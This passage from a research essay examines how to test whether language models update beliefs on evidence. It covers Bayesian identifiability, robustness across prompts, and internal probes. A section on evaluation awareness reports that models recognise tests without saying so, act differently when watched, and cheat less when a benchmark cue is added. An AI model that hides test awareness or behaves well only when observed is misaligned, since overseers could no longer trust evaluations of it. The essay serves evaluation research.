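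The track-record test for trust in a source can also distinguish these agents. In a longer version of the game, Arnold and colleagues scored Luna's reliability estimates over twelve rounds and showed it after each round whether the report had been true. Its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. A distrustful agent that is open to correction would raise its estimate in this way and begin to give the reports more weight. A half-strength agent that already believes the source is 80% accurate would learn nothing new from the record and keep answering 2/3.

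With a person, it would also help to use evidence that nobody reports to them, such as chips they draw themselves. This is less conclusive with a language model, because the chips are only described in a prompt, and the model may doubt that description too.

### When observed beliefs can refute Bayes' rule

The distrustful agent is a Bayesian with an unusual view of what the evidence means. If a tester allows any such view, hardly any record of beliefs can show that a system isn't Bayesian. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) proves this even for an analyst who knows the prior that a large group of people share and the exact distribution of their posteriors. The analyst doesn't know how the people planned to interpret the signals they might receive.

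A group whose members all start at 0.5 and end at 0.9 could still be Bayesian, although the shift looks like a gross violation of the martingale property. They could have expected a signal that raises the credence to 0.9 with probability 5/9, and another that lowers it to 0 with probability 4/9. The expected posterior is then 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, which equals the prior, and everyone happened to receive the favourable signal. The same kind of explanation works for any posteriors over a finite list of possibilities, provided that the prior gave each possibility some chance. The group's responses are inconsistent with Bayes' rule only if it comes to believe something to which it had given no chance.

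There are more exceptions for quantities without an upper limit. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that posteriors for these quantities can rule out Bayesian updating by having heavier tails than the prior, that is, by giving far more weight to extreme values.

Tests that can reject Bayesian updating using less extreme evidence also make an assumption about what the agent expects. The martingale test assumes that the agent expects each signal about as often as the signal occurs. The distrustful agent violates that assumption. If it starts at 0.9 and the source really is 80% accurate, a supporting report raises its credence to 0.947 and an opposing one lowers it to 0.818. Supporting reports arrive 74% of the time, so its average posterior is 0.914, above its starting credence, and a long enough test would classify it as entrenched.

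Molavi also restates a result by Shmaya and Yariv that makes a weaker assumption, that the agent considers a signal possible if and only if it can occur. For a yes-or-no claim, the prior must then lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless nobody's credence changes. The group that moved together from 0.5 to 0.9 fails this test, while the distrustful agent passes. Laboratory tests like Edwards's assume more, because they calculate the correct posterior from the likelihoods that the experimenter states. A wrong answer there shows that the system doesn't follow Bayes' rule, doesn't believe the description of the evidence, or both.

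### Bets before the evidence and rarer signals

Bets that an agent makes before the evidence arrives can reveal more. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, review a theorem, first formalized by Ghirardato, that requires data on bets that depend on both the claim and the signal. An agent is dynamically consistent if the bet it would choose in advance for a given signal is the same one it chooses after seeing that signal. Under the theorem, such an agent is a Bayesian with its own model of the signals, and its bets uniquely identify that model.

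The proof starts from the agent's advance bets, which show how probable it thinks each combination of claim and signal is. Dynamic consistency then forces its later bets to follow the corresponding conditional probabilities, which are what Bayes' rule produces.

In the central example, the tester could offer a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and is refunded if the report opposes the claim. The distrustful agent would pay up to 67 cents for it, both before the report and after a supporting one. A half-strength agent that reasons correctly about future reports would pay up to 80 cents before the report but only 67 cents after a supporting one. This drop rules out every Bayesian explanation, whatever it assumes about the source.

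If the half-strength agent also offered 67 cents beforehand, it would be dynamically consistent. Its bets would then match those of a Bayesian who distrusts the source, and these data could not distinguish the two. The tester should ask for the two prices in separate conversations.

Noor and Yang's own contribution is a test for a particular kind of distrust. Their agent gives the stated description of the evidence a weight of τ, its degree of trust, and gives an alternative explanation the rest. For a claim that is true or false, the rule is

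posterior odds = prior odds × [τs₁ + (1 − τ)r₁] / [τs₀ + (1 − τ)r₀]

Here s₁ and s₀ are the stated probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and r₁ and r₀ are the same probabilities under the alternative explanation.

A distrustful agent responds to how rare the evidence is, as well as to its likelihood ratio. Suppose a laboratory test gives a positive result in 80% of cases when a claim is true and 20% when it is false. A second test gives a positive in only 8% and 2% of cases and usually returns "inconclusive". Both positives have a likelihood ratio of 4, so the half-strength agent answers 2/3 after either one. A distrustful agent with τ = 5/9, which suspects that positives may appear half the time whatever the truth, also answers 2/3 after the common result. It answers 0.53 after the rare one, because a malfunction is then a much more plausible explanation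 for the positive.

This agent lacks a property that Noor and Yang call Homogeneity, which means that a signal affects the posterior only through its likelihood ratio, however rare the signal is. Grether's rule and the other non-Bayesian rules they compare all have this property. They cite an experiment by Saeed in which people updated less on average when the signal was rarer, even though the prior and likelihood ratio were held fixed.

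This test also avoids a weakness of using the 99% source, because making the signals rarer doesn't change the strength of the evidence. With the 99% source, an agent whose evidence coefficient shrinks as evidence gets stronger, as people's does, might answer 0.77 without distrusting the source. But the test detects only distrust with a fixed τ and a fixed alternative. An agent that discounts all likelihood ratios in the same way would still answer 2/3 both times.

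### Beliefs and goals behind the same choice

A record of choices has a further problem, because what a system does depends on what it wants as well as what it believes. Imagine an assistant that blocks a payment when it thinks fraud is probable enough. Its threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fraud)

The table shows three assistants that all block the same payment.

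| Credence in fraud | Cost of a missed fraud, relative to a false alarm | Threshold for blocking | Evidence coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 20% | 1 |
| 80% | Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times | 33% | 0.5 |

Adding evidence doesn't distinguish the three assistants. They all block the payment until the combined evidence favours innocence by more than 4 to 1, then release it. The half-strength assistant treats 4 to 1 evidence as 2 to 1, but its credence started closer to its threshold. All three assistants' choices would match for every sequence of evidence, so a tester who saw only choices could mistake a difference in goals for underreaction.

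Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealed Information* that an analyst can rationalize any choices if free to pick both the agent's prior and its goals, for instance by supposing that the agent was indifferent between all the actions it took. Choices become informative once the goals are fixed. If an assistant blocks 90% of payments, and blocking a legitimate payment is as bad as releasing a fraudulent one, its credence in fraud is at least 50% for each payment it blocks and at most 50% for each one it releases. If it is Bayesian, its prior must therefore be between 45% and 95%.

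An analyst who knows an agent's payoffs can sometimes rule out rational updating from one sequence of actions, even without knowing the agent's prior or information. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) consider a firm that can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong. It can also wait, which multiplies the eventual payoff by δ. If δ is 0.7, waiting earns at most 3.5, while choosing by a coin toss today earns 4 on average, whichever technology is better. No prior and no news, past or expected, could therefore justify waiting. The same argument applies at any δ below 0.8.

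Other choices look just as foolish but are consistent with the Bayesian model. A chief executive who pays 1 to start a project and then abandons it does worse than one who never starts, whatever the project's prospects, but may have received good news before starting and bad news afterwards. A rule against starting would also stop executives who go on to earn 2 by finishing, since nobody can tell the two groups apart at the start. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that, in general, a sequence of actions refutes the Bayesian model only if some rule for deviating, based only on earlier actions, would improve the payoff along that sequence in every state of the world without reducing any other payoff.

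A large sample can refute a hypothesis that fits each case on its own. If a share x of executives abandon the project and all the others earn 2, the average payoff is −x + 2(1 − x). This is negative when x exceeds 2/3, so if more than two-thirds of executives started and then abandoned the project, the executives could not all have been rational and had the same payoffs. The theorem assumes that actions do not affect what the agent learns, so it doesn't directly cover an AI agent that decides which files to open. Makris and Renou have since extended the result for single sequences to such cases.

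If the payoffs are unknown, shared information can be used instead. In *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, Deb and Renou (2021) consider several agents who see the same evidence and hold the same belief but have different thresholds. The agent with the lower threshold should say yes whenever the other does. Suppose one employer invites a male applicant for interview and rejects a female one, and another employer does the reverse. Their decisions refute the model in which each employer has a fixed threshold, but still fit one in which employers share beliefs and apply different thresholds to men and women.

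If each agent may have unrestricted private information, any pattern of choices can be explained. Two language models can interpret identical prompts differently, so it is doubtful that they share beliefs. Shared beliefs are more plausible for copies of one model that receive different instructions about how serious different errors are. If the copy with the lower threshold for acceptance rejects cases that the other accepts, and does so more often than noise would explain, the instructions changed something besides the threshold.

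### Choosing among rules for a short series

Even when beliefs are reported as numbers and the evidence is known, a short series of responses fits many updating rules. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI assistant on three tasks of ten rounds each. After every round, they learned whether the assistant had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their beliefs moved 0.49 times as far as a Bayesian benchmark, which makes them look like agents who update about half as much as a Bayesian would.

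67% of the reports didn't change. Among those that did, the slope was 0.95. Selecting the reports that changed also selects the larger movements, so this figure doesn't prove that people updated almost perfectly when they updated. Some unchanged reports may also reflect changes in belief too small for the person to bother reporting. Still, reports that mostly stay the same and occasionally jump are very different from reports that move halfway every time, and the average slope cannot distinguish them.

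Biswas and colleagues compared 18 candidate rules on the individual series, then ran a recovery test like the one for learning rates to check whether fitting could identify the rule behind each simulated series. With 25 series per rule, it identified the rule in 60% of series for a rule that never updates, 48% for one that updates only after enough evidence, and 40% for one that treats good and bad news differently. For the other four rules they list, it succeeded in only 4% to 16%. They therefore use the winning rules to describe the series, not to diagnose the people.

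The probability that a label is correct can also differ from the recovery rate. Suppose the procedure recognises 60% of the series produced by the rule that never updates, but gives the same label to 20% of the others. If half of all series come from that rule, 75% of the series with that label are labelled correctly, but if only a tenth do, the figure falls to 25%. The tester therefore needs a full table of how often the procedure mistakes each rule for each of the others, and a rough estimate of how common each rule is.

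Restricting the list of candidate dispositions makes a conclusion possible, but the conclusion then depends on the list. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, one rule explained the behaviour of the most participants when three rules were compared, but a fourth rule explained the most once it was added. The study also compares how restrictive the rules are, because a rule that could fit almost any behaviour gains little support from fitting the behaviour observed.

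In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, Epstein and Patel (2024) show how to report only what the data support. In one application, they infer how common different updating rules are in a population whose information the analyst cannot see. Without assumptions about that information, almost any distribution of beliefs fits. Each added assumption narrows the set of possible answers, and the analyst reports the whole set. Similarly, in the central example, a tester with only the 80% source should report that the model either underweights evidence or distrusts the source, without choosing between them.

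Checking predictions against sequences held out of the fitting penalises rules that fit noise. To distinguish between two rules, however, the held-out sequences must differ from the fitted ones in a way that makes the rules' predictions differ. Both agents predict 2/3 for every new report from an 80% source, so holding out half of those reports would confirm both.

It is better to choose evidence for which the candidate dispositions predict different responses. The experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026) included signals with no diagnostic value, which should not change the belief. After such a signal, some of its four candidate rules leave the belief unchanged, while others reset it to 0.5. If earlier signals have brought the belief to 0.8, the two predictions differ by 30 percentage points, but they are identical if the belief is still at 0.5.

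A recovery test can also show whether a design will work before the tester runs it on the model. For the central example, the tester would simulate half-strength and distrustful agents with realistic noise. With only 80% sources, the procedure would do no better than chance at any sample size. Adding 99% sources and rare signals should make it reliable, except for agents that discount in step. The simulation covers only the rules the tester thought of. If even the best-fitting rule misses the real model's average answers by more than noise can explain, the tester's list of rules is incomplete.

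### When a predictive summary is enough

Forecasting a model's answers doesn't require knowing the process behind them if new cases resemble the old ones. An evidence coefficient of 0.5 predicts an answer of 2/3 after a report from an 80% source, whether the model is halving the evidence or distrusting the source. In such cases the coefficient is a useful summary, and success on held-out cases is enough to support it. If no possible observation could distinguish two agents, there would be no further difference between them to predict.

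The reply fails when a change in conditions affects the candidates differently. After a long record showing that the source is right 80% of the time, a distrustful agent that learns from the record will move to about 0.8, while the half-strength agent stays at 2/3. A forecast based on the coefficient would be right only about the half-strength agent.

The inference also fails when it relies on an average over separate behaviours. Arnold and colleagues found that models often gave a participant a reliability of exactly 0.5, which amounts to discarding the report, but almost never gave a figure between 0.5 and 0.6. With high reasoning effort, Luna gave participants described as a Black male professor and a white male professor the same average reliability, 0.77. Yet it discarded the Black professor's reports 27% of the time and the white professor's 10% of the time, and trusted the Black professor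 more in the remaining cases. Although the averages are equal, an assistant that acted only on reports with a reliability above 0.6 would ignore the Black professor nearly three times as often.

When the researchers warned Luna, at low effort, that the reports were not always accurate, the average reliability it attributed to the reports it kept fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for participants described as Black, and from 13% to 37% for those described as white. For participants described as Black, the lower trust in the kept reports alone would have reduced the overall average from about 0.72 to 0.68. With the extra discarding, it fell to about 0.58.

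The success of attempts to correct a model depends even more on the process behind its responses. If someone thought Luna was marking down certain participants because of their descriptions, they might tell it to treat the description as irrelevant. Arnold and colleagues tried this, and Luna then discarded between 63% and 93% of the reports from every group, including participants with no description.

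## Judging whether a result holds outside the test

Adding one sentence led GPT-5.6 Luna to discard most of the reports it received, so a coefficient measured without that sentence would have poorly predicted the model's behaviour when the sentence was included. Every test fixes dozens of such details. A measured tendency counts as a disposition of the system only if it persists when the details that will vary in use are changed.

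### What has to stay stable

The main conditions that can affect whether a result holds outside the test are the wording of the prompt, the domain, the session length, the reasoning setting, the system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) and the model version.

A result can still show a disposition if it holds only under certain conditions, as long as the tester states them. Glass is fragile even though it survives a fall when wrapped in foam. Similarly, a model may reliably underweight earlier coin tosses when it answers immediately but weigh them correctly when it reasons in writing first. A report that didn't say which setting was tested would mislead anyone who uses the other one.

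Seemingly trivial formatting details can change how much weight a model gives the evidence. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, Llama 3.1 8B treated a record of 64 tosses as worth about 17 tosses when the record had no session heading, but only 11 when a heading introduced it as session 1 of 1. Splitting the record into eight headed sessions raised the weight back to 17, but in Qwen3.8-27B, going from one headed session to eight lowered it from 28 to 9.

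A small test rarely finds a significant difference between two settings, so the absence of one does not establish stability. Suppose the evidence coefficient is 0.50 under one wording and 0.55 under another, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.25. The data are consistent with no change and with a change of 0.25. An equivalence test checks whether the whole interval lies inside a tolerance. Li and colleagues set their tolerance at the average difference in slope between four wordings of the same evidence, which was 0.07 for Llama and 0.16 for Qwen3-8B.

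Models can also rank in the same order on two tasks even when the size of their responses changes. Suppose three models have evidence coefficients of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on poker chips, and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on laboratory reports. The two sets of coefficients are perfectly correlated, so the chip results can be used to predict which model will respond most to a report. But the third model underreacts to chips and overreacts to reports, so a prediction from its chip results would give the wrong direction for its error on reports.

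Noise lowers the correlation between tasks even when the disposition is the same in both:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, or how well each correlates with an independent repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, the two tests will correlate at only 0.5 even if the disposition is perfectly stable. This is one reason Augenblick and Rabin found a much higher correlation among people who forecast often. A tester who finds a low correlation should therefore check the reliabilities before concluding that the tendency is specific to the task.

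The six conditions, with two versions each, make 64 combinations, and it is best to test them all, as in a test of social pressure. At 40 trials per combination, that is 2,560 answers, which an automated test can easily collect.

### The same models in four activities

No published study of language models seems to report how an updating coefficient on one task correlates with the same coefficient on another. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They measured how much several models changed their views during different activities by asking the same question before and after each one.

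In two of the activities, another model argued with the model being tested, either debating it from assigned sides or trying to persuade it for ten rounds. These questions were moral dilemmas and requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the other two activities, the model read political texts or researched on the web, and the questions came from political surveys. The researchers also recorded actions, such as which tool the model chose for a task, and had GPT-5-mini judge what view each action implied.

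The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
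| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

These averages are enough for a rough calculation of how well one activity predicts another:

| Activities compared | Models | Correlation for stated views | Correlation for actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and persuasion | 4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Reading and research | 6 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Debate and reading | 4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

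The pattern suggests that models differ in how much they yield to an opponent and, separately, in how much they absorb from what they read. GPT-5 changed its stated views most in arguments and least in its own research. With four models, though, even a correlation of 0.92 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The topics also differed between activities, so the low correlations in the last row could reflect the difference between moral and political questions.

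Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model independently picks one side of a dilemma with probability p each time, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% at p = 0.6 and 18% at p = 0.9. The true rate of chance changes is probably lower, since current models tend to repeat their most likely answer, but the published table has no column for repeat runs without an activity in between. A model may also switch from refusing a request to answering it without changing its credence.

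### Drift over a long session

Geng and colleagues tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet in conversations of two to ten rounds. The models' stated views changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing in later rounds. A short test that recorded only stated views would have missed much of the later change in their actions. The models also read passages of 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens. Longer passages from two conservative books generally produced larger changes, while any change from two progressive books usually appeared early.

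A model's view can change over a long session while its disposition stays the same. A model whose evidence coefficient stays at 0.8 will still change its view a lot if it reads enough one-sided evidence. To find out whether the disposition has changed, a tester can run the same short bag-and-chips test at the start of the session and at several later points, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after a long political text, the tester can repeat the procedure with a neutral text of the same length to see whether the length or the political content caused the drop.

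A model may also be right to shift its credences as context accumulates. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. The system counts a result as surprising if it moves a model's average credence by at least 0.3. When GPT-5-mini judged each hypothesis in isolation, about 85 of every 200 results were surprising. When the prompt included the 25 most similar earlier findings, that number fell by about 32, because the model's priors were already closer to the results.

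The earlier findings removed about 54% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Including every earlier finding instead of the most similar 25 reduced the number of surprises by only 28. Drift was therefore an improvement on average, but the size of the improvement depended on how the system chose its context. Geng and colleagues' political and moral questions have no results to check against, so their figures show how far the models moved but not whether they should have.

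### Whether actions follow stated beliefs

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in a model's actions broadly align with changes in its stated beliefs, but only partly match them in size. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25% of its stated views and 40% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed 55% of its stated views and 41% of its actions.

Similar percentages would not show that a model's stated views and actions change together either. If GPT-5 changed its stated view on 55% of questions and its action on 41%, both could have changed on as many as 41% of the questions, or on none, since the two figures add up to less than 100%. A tester therefore has to report how often both changed, how often only one did, and whether they changed in the same direction.

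### How recognising a test can change the result

A model may notice that a situation is artificial and act differently because of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes two opposite effects in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A model that believes the services around it are simulated may do things it would avoid if they were real, so the test overstates misconduct. If it recognises that it is in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, it may hold back, so the test understates misconduct.

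Models mention being tested far more often during tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 stated it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such evaluations, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of production traffic.

The UK institute reported a much higher figure in December 2026. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises this finding, and the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also gives the figure. This figure isn't comparable with the GPT-5.2 figures, because considering a possibility is a weaker condition than stating it as a fact.

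The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model's silence about a test is not evidence that it is unaware of the test. Anthropic likewise writes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model does not always put its awareness into words. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the earlier Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test but did not say so.

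Two results from November 2026 suggest that recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour in some cases but not others. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance when the description was correct and worsened it when the description was wrong.

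In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A result about how test cues affect one model may therefore not hold even for the next version.

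### What recognition means for updating tests

The 96% figure makes it nearly useless to compare runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test with runs in which it did not. Only about eight of every 200 runs would fall in the second group, and those would probably also have the most realistic scenes, so any difference could come from the scenes themselves. The figure does not show that the model behaved differently when it considered the possibility of a test, or that it would misreport its credence in a coin.

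Suppose the average evidence coefficient in such a test is 0.90. If it is also 0.90 in the 96% of runs where the model considers a test, it must be 0.90 in the rest. If it is 0.92 in the 96%, the coefficient in the rest must be

(0.90 − 0.96 × 0.92) / 0.04 = 0.42

An error of 0.02 in the first group changes the estimate for the second from near-ideal updating to severe underreaction. So if the model nearly always suspects it is being tested, its average result is almost no evidence of how it updates when it doesn't suspect a test.

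For updating tests, the bigger danger is probably that the model recognises a textbook exercise and calculates the answer, which it would not do with ordinary evidence. Hsu and Arnesen's finding about stated objectives also suggests this. Balancing supporting and opposing evidence does not help, because it removes only a constant shift in the model's answers, and calculating changes how the model responds to the evidence.

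A tester can measure how much a result depends on the model's guess about the test's objective by adding a line to some of the prompts at random. The line might describe the exercise as a test of Bayesian reasoning or, misleadingly, as a test of loyalty to a first impression. A coefficient that stays at 0.6 under both descriptions is unlikely to come from a guess about the objective. Adding only "this is a test" is less informative, because it gives the model little new information if it already suspects it is being tested.

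The opposite approach is to make the test more like real use. Telling a model in its system prompt that it is deployed is not enough. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation, and prompts in the style of AI researchers raised it further. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a simulated scene, then continued with the most realistic version. OpenAI's simulated deployments start from real past conversations, and GPT-5.2's rates of test awareness in them were within 2.6 times the production rates.

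Realistic tests are harder to score because natural evidence rarely has a known likelihood ratio. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers steered one language model as it wrote, using eight internal patterns arranged in a ring. At each token, the active pattern had a 95% chance of staying active, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average before a neighbouring pattern replaced it. The text looked natural, but the researchers could calculate how probable each token was under each pattern. This let them compare a second model's belief state with the credences an ideal observer would hold about the hidden pattern as the text unfolded.

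### What internal evidence adds

That comparison relies on reading beliefs from a model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe such readings in *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context*. Li and colleagues summarise this line of research as decoding the belief of a model that is continuing a stream of evidence. The decoded belief does not depend on how the model words an answer or rounds a percentage. A tester can also follow it between answers, without asking questions that might change the result.

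Probing an agent's beliefs at different times can help locate an error. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes probes that estimate an agent's beliefs about its position, a key and a door in a grid world, just before it reasons and just before it acts. If the agent correctly believed that it had the key before reasoning but lost that belief by the end, the reasoning would be the likely source of the error. If the belief were still correct just before a wrong action, the fault would lie in how the agent used it.

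But a probe can detect information that hardly affects the model's decisions, as Kawada and Kellis found when a Llama model judged proposed answers. *Erased, rerouted, or rescaled?* (2026), a companion paper to the coin study, examines this gap in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It distinguishes the information a probe can still decode from the information the model still uses in its decisions. A probe that works equally well before and after post-training could therefore miss a change in how the model updates on evidence.

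Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode their flight-recommendation models' belief about the traveller from the middle layers onwards, but they acknowledged that the probes could not establish whether that belief caused the recommendation. To test this, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They should make the change early, because an edit just before the answer may only push the model towards a particular word. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore repeats its edits at the end of the input prompt, using random directions as a control.

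Editing an internal signal can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally need that signal. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) examines an internal signal in two video models for whether they have enough evidence to answer. Adding the signal made the models commit to an answer more readily, and larger additions had larger effects. But removing it disrupted the models no more specifically than an unrelated edit of the same size. The signal can therefore influence commitment, but the models may not need it.

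Failed edits are even harder to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first checked its method by pushing the model towards a different answer at the point where it would give one. The answer did not change in any of 400 cases, so the method could not show whether the decoded information mattered elsewhere. In a second, exploratory experiment, the researchers swapped whole internal states. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap, but they had not decided in advance how small a difference would count as no effect. Experiments on a model's internal states need equivalence tests as much as behavioural experiments do.

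### What a public report should disclose

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations requires reports to identify the claim they test and share the evidence that the result is valid, including checks for refusals and for shortcuts that earn credit without the behaviour in question. It sorts most claims into what a model can do, how well a safeguard works and how models compare. A claim about a disposition fits none of these neatly, because it concerns what a model usually does. A reader can judge such a claim only if the report includes:

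- the exact model version, the dates of testing, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and any tools
- the full prompts, including where the question stood and whether the model could see its earlier answers
- the likelihood ratios and where they came from, or a statement that only the direction of the evidence is known
- the readout, the treatment of answers at 0 and 100, and the number of refusals and unreadable answers
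- the noise between identical calls and the effect of neutral text
- the hypotheses fixed in advance, and every setting in which the tendency weakened or reversed
- the rival dispositions that the test could not exclude
- how often the model mentioned a test, how the tester looked for this, and whether adding a test cue changed the result

A report that claims a model is transparent about its beliefs should also show whether the model's stated credences predict its choices, and whether new evidence changes both in the same way. If the claim rests on written reasoning, the report should also test whether that reasoning mentions the evidence that changed the answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. A transparency result for one version of a model therefore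 needs repeating for the next.

The kind of evidence also limits the claim:

| Evidence | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | "In these settings, the model moved half as far as the ideal observer" | The internal cause, and behaviour in settings that the test did not resemble |
| Behaviour with internal access | "This internal state encodes the credence, and changing it changed the answer" | Other routes to the same answer, and how often the state matters in use |
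| Records of real use | "The model changed its answer after 12% of users' objections in October" | Whether it should have changed those answers |

Records of real use avoid most of the problems with artificial scenes, but users choose when to object. If they mostly object to wrong answers, a high rate of changed answers could reflect good updating. Rare behaviour also takes many records to find. A tester needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that happens once in 10,000.

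Outside researchers usually can't see these records. OpenAI has therefore tried its deployment simulations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, in place of private ones. The same conversations could also be used to test updating. The tester would copy a real conversation up to just before a user's reply, then randomly add a sound objection, an empty objection or a neutral remark to each copy. The setting would come from real use, and the random assignment would let the tester identify what caused any change in the answer.
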